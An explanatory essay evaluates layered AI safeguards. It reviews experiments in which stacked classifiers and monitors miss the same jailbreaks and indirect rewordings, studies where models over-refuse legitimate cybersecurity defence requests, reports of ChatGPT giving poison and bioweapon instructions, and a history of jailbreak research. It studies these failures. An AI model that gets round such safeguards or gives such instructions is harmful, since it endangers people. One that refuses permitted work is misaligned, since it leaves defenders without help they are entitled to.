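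Nearly all the protection from the seven safeguards came from the classifier, which cut the attack's success rate from 74 per cent to 3 per cent. Another safeguard, which tries several altered copies of a prompt and takes a vote, reduced the rate to 65 per cent on its own. The other five made no measurable difference. With all seven in place, the attack succeeded 2.3 per cent of the time, but the difference between that and the classifier's 3 per cent was too small for the experiment to detect.

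The researchers removed the classifier and attacked the other six safeguards together to measure what stacking added. The best of the six alone let through 65 per cent of requests. In the separate tests, 47 per cent of requests had got past every one of the six, so a developer would have expected the combination to let through that share. Together, they let through 57 per cent, which was less than half the expected improvement. The researchers also tested four pairs, and none did better than its stronger member alone.

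When the researchers compared which requests got past each safeguard, the correlations between pairs of safeguards that excluded the classifier ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. The experiment doesn't support attributing this to a shared design flaw, because two separate runs of the attack on the unprotected model had a correlation of 0.62. Some harmful requests were easier to get answered than others, with or without a safeguard, and by one estimate this explained 71 per cent of the association. A developer who adds a safeguard that works differently may therefore still not get independent failures.

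The experiment also suggests that a safeguard's miss rate depends on the attack. The filter for unnatural text blocked every prompt from one kind of attack and none from another. The classifier's miss rate rose from 3 per cent to 19 per cent when the researchers switched to an attack that used a thirtieth of the search effort.

These percentages should not be applied to Claude or ChatGPT, because Alotaibi and Ahmed tested two old seven-billion-parameter models and set four of the safeguards to raise very few false alarms. On the other model, Llama 2, the attack succeeded too rarely to compare pairs of safeguards usefully, although the six together again let through more than the separate tests predicted (6.3 per cent against 1.3). An AI model graded the answers, and a human reviewer often disagreed with it on difficult cases. Even for those services, though, the study is a reason not to infer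 the strength of the whole from tests of its parts, whether by multiplying miss rates or in some other way.

Safeguards can also miss the same requests as each other when nobody is trying to defeat them. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, prepared three versions of each of 647 harmful requests. The versions asked for the same thing but differed in how openly they stated the aim. Google's Gemma-4-31B model answered 12 of the blunt versions, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones at least once in eight tries. For 86 per cent of the requests that changed from refused to answered, two AI graders both judged at least one answer harmful with respect to the original request, so the indirect versions were not just milder questions.

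Karne also ran seven monitors on the same requests, each set to flag 1 per cent of ordinary prompts. The monitors also flagged fewer requests as the wording became less explicit. On the indirect versions, they were 1.1 to 6.4 times as likely to flag a request that Gemma refused as one it answered. A monitor adds no protection when it blocks a request that the model would have refused anyway.

Qwen3Guard, one of the monitors, flagged 40 per cent of all the indirect requests. If its misses had been independent of Gemma's, it would have missed about 204 of the 340 requests that Gemma answered. It actually missed about 252, so the overlap let through roughly 48 more harmful requests. Most of those 252 requests would have got through even without the overlap, because Qwen3Guard was generally poor at detecting indirect requests.

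Adding more monitors helped little. Of the 344 requests that Gemma refused when worded bluntly but answered when worded more softly, the best single monitor missed 153. The best pair missed 108, but it also flagged 1.8 per cent of ordinary prompts. When Karne allowed the best single monitor the same rate of false alarms, it missed 116, only eight more than the pair. All seven together, limited to false alarms on 1 per cent of ordinary prompts, missed 184. Each monitor had to be made less sensitive to stay within the shared limit, and the extra coverage didn't make up for the lost sensitivity.

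This is a serious problem for a developer who relies on checking prompts, but Karne's monitors all judged the request before the model answered. OpenAI and Anthropic also check answers, which can be plainly dangerous even when the question is vague. The study also left out the most sensitive categories, because the model Karne used for rewriting refused them. Developers' own classifiers may well be strongest in those categories.

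Training can also shrink the blind spots that safeguards share. After Karne trained Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests at all three levels of explicitness, it caught 89 per cent of new indirect requests that Gemma answered, up from 24 per cent. False alarms stayed at about 1 per cent on ordinary prompts but rose from 0.4 to 9.4 per cent on harmless prompts containing alarming words, such as a programmer's question about how to "kill" a process.

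### What outside experts found

Experiments on layered safeguards built in a laboratory can show why layers might fail together, but they don't measure how well a commercial service resists misuse. The UK AI Security Institute, which has tested several commercial services, wrote in a December 2025 summary that it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. It also reported that the time experts needed to find one for biological misuse had risen about fortyfold, from minutes to several hours, between two models released six months apart.

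At least one developer made its service far harder to break within half a year, though layered safeguards did not make any of those systems unbreakable. A comparison of two models can't establish that the whole industry improved at that rate, or that the same protection covers fraud and hacking.

The institute's seven universal attacks on ChatGPT agent and its partial progress against Fable 5 are consistent with this pattern. The Fable 5 result is better for the developer, but the test was brief, so it is weak evidence of what the same people would have found with another month.

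Several hours is hard to interpret as a measure of protection. It could overstate the protection, because one expert can spend the hours and then post the jailbreak for everyone else. It could also understate it, because an ordinary attacker has to avoid bans and lacks the inside view that the institute had of ChatGPT agent's monitor. Needing several hours of specialist work may stop the amateur in the developers' threat scenarios, but a well-funded group can easily pay for it.

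Some of the most alarming accounts from outside experts don't test the safeguards of a finished service. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a New York Times story, opens with David Relman, a Stanford biosecurity expert whom an AI company had hired to test a chatbot before its release. The chatbot told him how to plan a massacre. This is evidence that the model could produce such instructions and didn't refuse, but it doesn't establish what the released product's classifiers and monitoring would have stopped.

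### Answers first, bans afterwards

The best public evidence about real users comes from a Wall Street Journal investigation published on 25 July 2026 (CybersecAsia, *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions*, 2026). Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, summarises its main findings. Hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons, and the chatbot had given instructions a high-school student could follow. Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the conversations and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate", according to the Journal's unnamed sources. OpenAI banned the users but didn't notify the authorities.

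Accounts of the investigation differ on the dates. Pearl places the conversations in the summer of 2025, while The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* says they have happened since that summer. It also says that OpenAI had internally flagged GPT-5 as high-risk in biology, and that employees kept finding problematic answers after its release, but the company still lowered the model's risk rating that autumn. Executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often because refusals might block health researchers.

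OpenAI told the Journal that most of the queries concerned poisons, that it trains its models to refuse harmful requests, and that it can identify and disrupt attempts to get harmful biological information. A spokesperson said its safety measures had become "significantly stronger", according to Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions*. The company also said it contacts the police when it identifies an imminent and credible risk, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*. US law doesn't generally require this. People had sent similar requests to Claude, Gemini and Grok.

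Calculating a failure rate from the figure of "hundreds" would require knowing how many similar requests OpenAI blocked. The figure also doesn't mean that hundreds of people were planning attacks. *ChatGPT, în centrul unui scandal uriaș*, a Romanian news article about the investigation, repeats the Journal's caution that some conversations may have been tests of the chatbots' limits, though the caution may apply only to the other companies' chatbots.

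Still, for at least some of these users, no safeguard stopped the answer, and enforcement came later. A late ban is least useful against poisoners, who may need only one good answer, and OpenAI says most of the queries were about poisons.

The Romanian article describes a user who got a detailed explanation of how to prepare ricin, a highly toxic substance, and then reportedly mentioned wanting to kill their parents. Banning the account could prevent further questions, but it couldn't take back the explanation or protect the parents. Only somebody outside the chat service could protect them, so the developer's decision whether to call the police is part of the defence.

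### What the safeguards cost everyone else

Safeguards whose mistakes overlap stop less misuse than independent ones, but they also refuse fewer harmless requests. If three safeguards each wrongly block 1 per cent of harmless requests, the service refuses 1 per cent of them when the mistakes are identical and almost 3 per cent when the mistakes are independent.

Alotaibi and Ahmed found that even this advantage could disappear. Tested one at a time, their seven safeguards between them led to refusals on 60 of 100 harmless prompts. With all seven running together, the system refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused by itself. It answered only two of 400 harmless prompts from a benchmark designed to reveal over-refusal. The unprotected model had refused 8 per cent of the first set and 16 per cent of the second. A system that refuses this often would be unsellable, but the experiment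 shows that safeguards can interact in ways that separate tests don't reveal.

An additional defence can make a model less safe. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, tested 11 defences on six open-weight models. One method, which rewords the prompt before the model answers it, raised the share of unsafe requests that Llama 3.1 accepted from 7.5 to 31.5 per cent. The most effective method, which makes the model examine the request first, cut the share that Google's Gemma 2 accepted from 11 per cent to zero, but Gemma then refused more than half of a set of safe prompts that contained sensitive words.

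Over-refusal is a practical problem for people who defend computer networks. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, collected 2,390 requests that students sent to chatbots while protecting live systems from professional attackers in a US competition. Every request had a legitimate purpose, but the models refused 291 of them, or 12.2 per cent. The refusal rate was 19.5 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2 per cent for GPT-4o and 6.6 per cent for Llama 3.3.

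The models refused most often where help mattered. They refused 43.8 per cent of requests about hardening a system against attack and 34.3 per cent of those about analysing malicious software, but none about reading logs. They refused 30.5 per cent of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2 per cent of the rest.

The models refused students more often when they explained that they were authorised. They refused 21.8 per cent of requests that mentioned the competition or the student's defensive role, and 11.6 per cent of the others. The requests with explanations might have been for harder tasks, so the researchers resubmitted them with the explanations removed, and the refusal rate fell to 13.7 per cent. A plausible reason is that attackers also claim to be authorised, and the models can't check whether such claims are true.

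This is good evidence for access programmes that check, outside the conversation, who a person is and what work they do. But the study covered models from 2024 and their own refusals, not the classifiers that developers have since added, so it doesn't measure how much layered safeguards hinder defenders. It also used text patterns to detect refusals, and counted vague answers and advice to consult a professional as well as outright denials. The 12.2 per cent is therefore best read as the share of requests on which a defender got less help than they needed, and newer models may do better or worse.

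Attackers can avoid some of this friction by using models without safeguards, as Campbell and colleagues point out, but a company that follows its own security rules usually can't. A layer that stops few attackers and many defenders could therefore leave networks less safe, even if it lowered the rate of harmful answers.

### Delay is a supportable claim, prevention is not

The evidence supports the claim that layered safeguards have made universal jailbreaks much harder to find on the subjects developers protect most heavily. The fortyfold increase that the institute found is the strongest evidence, because outside testers attacked real systems. Alotaibi and Ahmed's results suggest that one good classifier may contribute more than the number of layers, so listing five safeguards does not show that a service is safer than one with two.

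The evidence doesn't support claims that safeguards prevent misuse, such as OpenAI's claim that users of ChatGPT agent "cannot cause severe harm" by the routes it studied. Anthropic's 2026 aim of making jailbreaks slow and laborious enough to catch in time is easier to defend. Outside tests support the claim that jailbreaks are laborious. It is much less certain that developers detect them soon enough, and the Journal's investigation gives some reason to doubt that OpenAI does, at least when a single answer is enough to cause harm.

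Developers could settle much of this with two figures for the whole service: how often determined attackers get a harmful answer before being banned, and how many harmful answers banned users had already received. They can estimate the first with the kind of red-team test that Clymer and colleagues proposed. They could estimate the second from logs they already hold, although that estimate would leave out anyone who was never caught.

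## How far university research caused the change

By the time developers were promoting layered safeguards in 2025, university researchers had spent two years publishing ways around refusals. The best-known paper, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) by Zou and colleagues, made leading developers explain themselves to the New York Times. Such papers caused the change only if, without them, developers would have relied on refusals for longer or built different safeguards.

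No one can observe what developers would have done in 2023 without the papers, so the evidence of the papers' influence is indirect. If they did influence developers, the record should show that developers conceded some points only after researchers had made them. It should also show that developers cited the research when explaining their safeguards, or fixed products in response to particular papers. Who did the research also matters, because some of the academics worked for developers or later joined them.

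### Who said it first

The last column gives the point that each entry was the first in this table to make publicly.

| Date | Who | Statement or finding | New point |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | OpenAI, misuse post | Every stage of intervention has limits, and the company watches for misuse | Layers and enforcement |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI, ChatGPT launch | ChatGPT will sometimes respond to harmful instructions | Refusals can fail |
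| December 2022 | ChatGPT's users | Role-play jailbreaks spread online | Anybody can write an attack |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI, GPT-4 system card | Training on attempted jailbreaks does not fully solve them | Some jailbreaks survive training |
| April 2023 | Wolf and colleagues | Under certain assumptions, some prompt always brings back a rare behaviour | More training may never be enough |
| Early July 2023 | Wei and colleagues | Jailbreaks follow from the way developers train refusals | An explanation, and a reason to doubt that scale will help |
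| 11 July 2023 | Anthropic, Claude 2 launch | "No model is immune from jailbreaks" | None |
| 27 July 2023 | Zou and colleagues | Strings found on open models also work on closed ones | Automated attacks carry over between models |
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic, scaling policy | A thief could cheaply fine-tune away the refusals | A rough cost for removing refusals |
| October 2023 | Qi, Zeng and colleagues | Ten examples, costing under $0.20, are enough | A measured cost |
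| May 2024 | Google DeepMind, safety framework | Keeping a dangerous ability from every user is an open research problem | A developer says it has no complete solution |
| October 2024 | Anthropic, revised policy | Testers should assume that jailbreaks are possible | Jailbreaks become a planning assumption |
| February 2025 | Anthropic, classifier post | No fully robust deep-learning model is in production, as far as it knows | A developer ties jailbreaks to a failure of the whole field |
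| June 2026 | Anthropic, Fable 5 launch | Preventing universal jailbreaks completely is "likely impossible" | A developer calls the problem probably permanent |

The papers of July 2023 can't have prompted OpenAI's admissions, which came four to eight months earlier. OpenAI had also described monitoring and action against misusers before ChatGPT existed.

The order is less clear for Anthropic. *Jailbroken*, whose attacks had worked on Claude v1.3, appeared about a week before Anthropic wrote that no model was immune. Anthropic's staff may have had that paper in mind, but not the 27 July paper, because the companies learned of its attack only that week. Anthropic also had its own evidence from a long study of red teaming that it published in 2022 and that OpenAI cited in GPT-4's system card.

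OpenAI and Anthropic had also both warned about fine-tuning before Qi, Zeng and colleagues published their measurements in October 2023. The measurements were useful because they showed how little fine-tuning it took to weaken a model's refusals, but the developers already knew about the risk.

University researchers, however, were the first to suggest that models' vulnerability to attack might be permanent. In March 2023 OpenAI was still recommending monitoring "for now". By early July both Wolf and colleagues and Wei and colleagues had argued that more of the same training might never be enough. Zou and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how their attack could be adequately addressed, "if at all". Developers did not make comparable statements until 2024.

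University research could have caused the change only if it came first, but coming first doesn't prove that it did. Between 2023 and 2025 the developers also saw their own patches fail, which could have convinced them without the research that model refusals weren't enough.

### What the developers cite

A reference list gives some idea of which research a developer's staff had read and thought worth crediting. The counts below include papers with some form of "jailbreak" in the title, plus the paper by Zou and colleagues. A count by subject would be larger because it would also include tests such as HarmBench and several general papers on robustness.

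| Document | All references | On jailbreaks | Of those, written without the developer's staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 system card, 2023 | 105 | 0 | 0 |
| *Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025 | 50 | 14 | 10 |
| Anthropic, main text of the level 3 report, 2025 | Footnotes only | 2 | 0 |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent system card, 2025 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The count for GPT-4 is zero partly because the main university attack papers didn't exist yet. Two titles on the list mention red teaming, and one of those papers came from Anthropic and the other mainly from DeepMind. When OpenAI describes the GPT-4 classifier that rewarded refusals during training, the related work it credits is also DeepMind's. It cites university researchers on toxic text, bias and disinformation, but not on how users get past refusals. OpenAI evidently reached its admission without university research on that subject. The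 card describes another possible basis for it, which is that OpenAI had paid people to try to get around the refusals.

*Constitutional Classifiers* is the best evidence that university research helped cause the change. The ten outside papers come mainly from universities, including Carnegie Mellon, Princeton, Stanford and Berkeley, and Anthropic's researchers used this work. They explain that developers commonly train a model on successful attacks, but that this still leaves it open to universal jailbreaks. Their two examples are the attack by Zou and colleagues and *many-shot jailbreaking*, in which the attacker fills a very long prompt with invented examples of an assistant complying. The second comes from a 2024 paper by Anthropic staff and academics. After describing their own failed experiments with such training, they write, "These limitations led us to explore classifier-based safeguards."

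This is the closest any of the four documents comes to saying that a university paper changed what a developer built. But the paper is one of three reasons, and Anthropic's staff were involved in the other two.

*Constitutional Classifiers* also drew on university research for its tests. The researchers built the automated test of the improved classifiers by following a Stanford method that combines simple attacks into more complicated ones, and they took many of the simple attacks from published work. The classifiers themselves drew more on company research. Of the six earlier works that the paper discusses as classifier safeguards, four came from OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia. The fifth, from Carnegie Mellon, argued that filtering a model's output would stop many of the jailbreaks then in use, and Anthropic staff helped write the sixth.

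The 50 references surprisingly omit *Jailbroken* and the papers by Qi and colleagues on fine-tuning and on shallow refusals, although they include Qi's work on jailbreaks hidden in images. Yet Anthropic's finding that safety training didn't carry over reliably from ordinary text to computer code is much what Wei and colleagues would have predicted. Anthropic's researchers may have found this independently, or the idea may have been so familiar by 2025 that they didn't think to cite it. A missing reference is therefore weak evidence that a paper had no influence.

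The level 3 report illustrates the same problem. In the main text, Anthropic cites only two papers on jailbreaks, the one on classifiers and one on rapid response, and its staff co-wrote both. Someone counting university papers there would find none, but the classifiers are central to level 3, and their designers had credited university work three months earlier.

The only reference in the agent's system card is to StrongREJECT, a test developed at Berkeley, which OpenAI used to measure refusals. The agent gave safe responses between 98.7 and 99.6 per cent of the time, depending on the type of request. OpenAI argued separately that its monitors and bans made the service safe against biological misuse. University researchers had therefore supplied one of the tests, but nothing in the card indicates that they designed the safeguards.

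### Fixes for particular attacks

A developer's statement that it changed a product because of a named paper would be stronger evidence of the research's influence than a citation. Zou and colleagues disclosed their results before publication and predicted that the companies would stop the printed examples from working. In replies to the New York Times, the companies promised more work on robustness but named no fix.

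There is less evidence on fine-tuning. Anthropic's policy, as quoted in the level 3 report, warns that a service might not meet its red-teaming requirement if untrusted users could fine-tune the model without moderation. This closely matches the results of Qi and colleagues, but the policy doesn't cite them, and Anthropic had been worrying about fine-tuning before their paper appeared.

Fixes prompted by other outsiders are better documented. OpenAI patched all seven of the UK AI Security Institute's universal attacks on ChatGPT agent, and wrote that the institute's work let it improve the safeguards efficiently. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme exposed a software error in its prototype. Each group had an arrangement with the developer and attacked a particular system that the developer was still working on, so its findings were easy to turn into fixes. A university paper usually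 describes a weakness shared by many models, and each developer then has to decide what to do about it. Counting patches therefore probably understates the influence of university papers relative to that of these testers.

### People and money

So far the comparison has treated universities and developers as separate groups. Often they weren't.

This line of research began with Szegedy's 2013 paper on fooling image classifiers, which had authors from both universities and Google. Two of them, Wojciech Zaremba and Ilya Sutskever, later co-founded OpenAI. When Anthropic explained in 2025 why it doubted that jailbreaks would go away, it noted that researchers had described attacks of this kind more than ten years earlier. Zaremba and Sutskever could have reached the same pessimistic view from their own work.

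People continued to move between universities and AI companies, or to work in both. Aleksander Madry, who led OpenAI's work on its Preparedness Framework, is an MIT professor known for research on this kind of attack. Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon professor who told the New York Times that the July 2023 attack had no obvious solution, joined OpenAI's board in August 2024. Sam Toyer and Olivia Watkins helped write StrongREJECT and later worked on OpenAI research papers about robustness and the risks of open-weight models. Amnon Shashua, who helped write the proof by Wolf and colleagues, had co-founded AI21 Labs, one of the companies behind the joint statement of June 2022.

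Some academics advised developers without joining them. OpenAI names 41 outside people who tested GPT-4 before its release, including Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, which took part in the July 2023 attack. Any advice they gave OpenAI privately wouldn't appear in a reference list. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's researchers thank academics including Percy Liang of Stanford and Peter Henderson of Princeton for their comments, and the company Gray Swan for attacking early versions of the system. Gray Swan's founders include Kolter, Andy Zou and Matt Fredrikson, who published the 2023 attack with one other researcher.

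Developers also paid for some outside research. In its March 2022 post, OpenAI invited people studying bias and misuse to apply for subsidised use of its models. In October 2023, the Frontier Model Forum announced a fund of more than $10 million from its member companies and philanthropists, with red teaming among its priorities.

This makes credit hard to assign, but it is not a good reason to distrust the attacks, which other people can repeat and which embarrassed the companies. If a professor develops an attack at a university and then helps a company design its defences, the company's documents may cite only its own research, and the dated table would list the company as a separate source even though the same person was behind both. The tests of order and citation therefore probably give universities too little credit, though nobody can say by how much.

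### Other possible causes

ChatGPT's users have a strong claim to have caused the change. They were posting jailbreaks within days of the launch, more than three months before OpenAI released GPT-4 and acknowledged that jailbreaks still worked. Zou and colleagues even justified publishing their paper on the grounds that people were already sharing handmade jailbreaks widely, so it would add little harm for the time being. Users' jailbreaks were still influencing research two years later. *Constitutional Classifiers* gives as its examples of universal jailbreaks "Do Anything Now", which ChatGPT's users created, and "God-Mode", which came from a jailbreaker who goes by the name Pliny. It cites a university paper for "Do Anything Now", but that paper used jailbreaks collected from the public. OpenAI also watches social media for new attacks on its agent. Users' jailbreaks couldn't easily show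 that patching would never catch up, because a developer could look at each one and believe that the next round of training would fix it.

Developers' own experience best explains the early safeguards. OpenAI wrote in 2022 that deployment had taught it far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have. Internal and outside research had led it to expect dangers such as political disinformation and malicious code, so it first designed its detection systems to find those. Much of the misuse it then found was of other kinds, and it had to adapt. Outside research had therefore helped to misdirect its early detection work. OpenAI also said that academic tests often didn't reflect the misuse it saw. Some were too narrow, others grouped everything under "toxicity", and many used prompts unlike those of real customers. This is OpenAI's own account, and it flatters a company that was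 selling access to its models, but the details are specific and some are unflattering.

The approach of dangerous capabilities best explains *when* the strongest safeguards arrived. The attack by Zou and colleagues was already 22 months old when Anthropic activated level 3 for a new model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. Opus 4 did better than its predecessors on tasks such as acquiring a virus, and some outside testers told Anthropic that it behaved differently in kind from any model they had tested. On the same day, with the same knowledge of jailbreaks, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, whose improvements in this area were more modest, under only the baseline protections.

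The classifiers' subject matter also suggests that university research was not the main trigger. University attacks worked on requests about all kinds of wrongdoing. If they had been the main trigger, the new classifiers would probably have covered fraud and hacking too, but at first they covered only biological weapons. The classifiers' designers say in a footnote that they did the work under Anthropic's scaling policy, to prepare for more capable models. Their paper cites the university research only as a reason for choosing classifiers over more training, not as a reason for acting at all.

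Governments tested systems, and at the Seoul summit they obtained promises from sixteen companies. The tests led to repairs, as with the seven attacks on ChatGPT agent. The promises came too late to explain the basic change, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published their policies. The summit may have done more to spread the approach to other companies.

Dislike of over-refusal also kept developers from responding to jailbreaks by simply training their models to refuse more. OpenAI had already had to correct over-refusal in an early version of GPT-4. A separate classifier lets a developer be strict about a narrow subject only. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes an improved system whose settings were chosen to catch the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on mistakes. On one collection of real conversations, for instance, the classifiers could raise the share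 of multi-turn exchanges wrongly refused by at most half a percentage point. This kind of commercial pressure explains why the safeguards were narrow and separate from the model, but not why developers wanted more protection, since customers annoyed by refusals would have preferred no safeguards at all.

Finally, much of the new approach is ordinary computer security. Anthropic says that it set up its bounty programme "following best practices for securing high-value software". It also says that many of its protections against theft of the model follow practices established elsewhere, such as requiring a second person to approve access to the weights. Rate limits, monitoring and account bans were already familiar to companies running online services. The idea that imperfect layers can cover for one another has an older academic source. The classifier paper credits *Human Error*, a 1990 book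 by the psychologist James Reason, for the "Swiss cheese" picture, in which each slice has holes but none should run through the whole stack. Security habits made layers an easy choice once developers had accepted that refusals would fail. Those habits had long been available, though, so something else must have persuaded developers to rely on them more.

### A separate answer for each part of the change

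University research had little to do with developers *admitting jailbreaks*. OpenAI admitted them before the main papers appeared, and its users and hired testers are enough to explain why. Anthropic's case is less clear because *Jailbroken* appeared a week before Claude 2 launched, but Anthropic's earlier red teaming is enough to explain its admission too.

University research probably contributed most to the view that jailbreaks are a permanent problem. University researchers argued this before developers did, and they explained why better training wouldn't be enough, which users' jailbreaks alone could not show. Anthropic's appeal to a decade of failed defences in machine learning rests on this research, though companies did some of it. The main doubt is whether developers needed the 2023 papers in particular, since they employed people who knew the older history and their own attempts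 at patching kept failing.

Universities and AI developers share the credit for the design of classifiers. OpenAI had a moderation classifier before any of these papers, and Anthropic was using one by September 2023. Attacks developed by university researchers helped persuade Anthropic's researchers that training wasn't enough, and helped them test the stronger classifiers they built. Anthropic then deployed those classifiers when its models neared a threshold. Without the university research, developers would almost certainly still have built classifiers, but perhaps later and with weaker testing.

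Jailbreak research had very little to do with the adoption of *access controls*. OpenAI had used a waiting list for its API before ChatGPT existed. The later programmes for vetted biologists and security teams address the problem of dual-use requests. Anthropic says it built its verification system to avoid blanket restrictions that might hinder legitimate use. Rising capabilities and complaints about over-refusal are enough to explain these programmes.

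University research had the least influence on enforcement against accounts. OpenAI was stopping people who misused its models in 2022, and it changed its methods in response to the abuse it found. Academics such as Narayanan and Kapoor later argued that monitoring by the company hosting a model was a better defence than refusals, but developers had already been monitoring use for years.

These conclusions rest on what companies chose to publish, and those about permanence and classifiers could change with better evidence. Internal documents would help most, especially dated design proposals from the second half of 2023 and what Anthropic, Google and OpenAI wrote to one another's critics and their own staff after the disclosure that July. The universities would deserve more credit than this section gives them if Anthropic set up its classifier project within weeks of that disclosure, and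 less if the project began with the first drafts of the scaling policy. A record of which patches followed which papers would settle the question of specific fixes.

Accounts by the staff involved would help too, particularly by people who moved from universities to developers, because the explanations in the documents are brief. OpenAI's 2022 post is a retrospective, but it covers GPT-3 and predates the attack papers. Anthropic explains its choice of classifiers in a few sentences of a related-work section, where researchers are expected to credit other people's papers.

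Zou and colleagues wrote that their techniques were straightforward and had appeared in similar forms before, and that any team determined to get harmful content out of a model would eventually have found them. They were defending their decision to publish the paper, so they had a reason to play down its importance. But if they were right, the paper's main effect was that developers learned of the weakness sooner.
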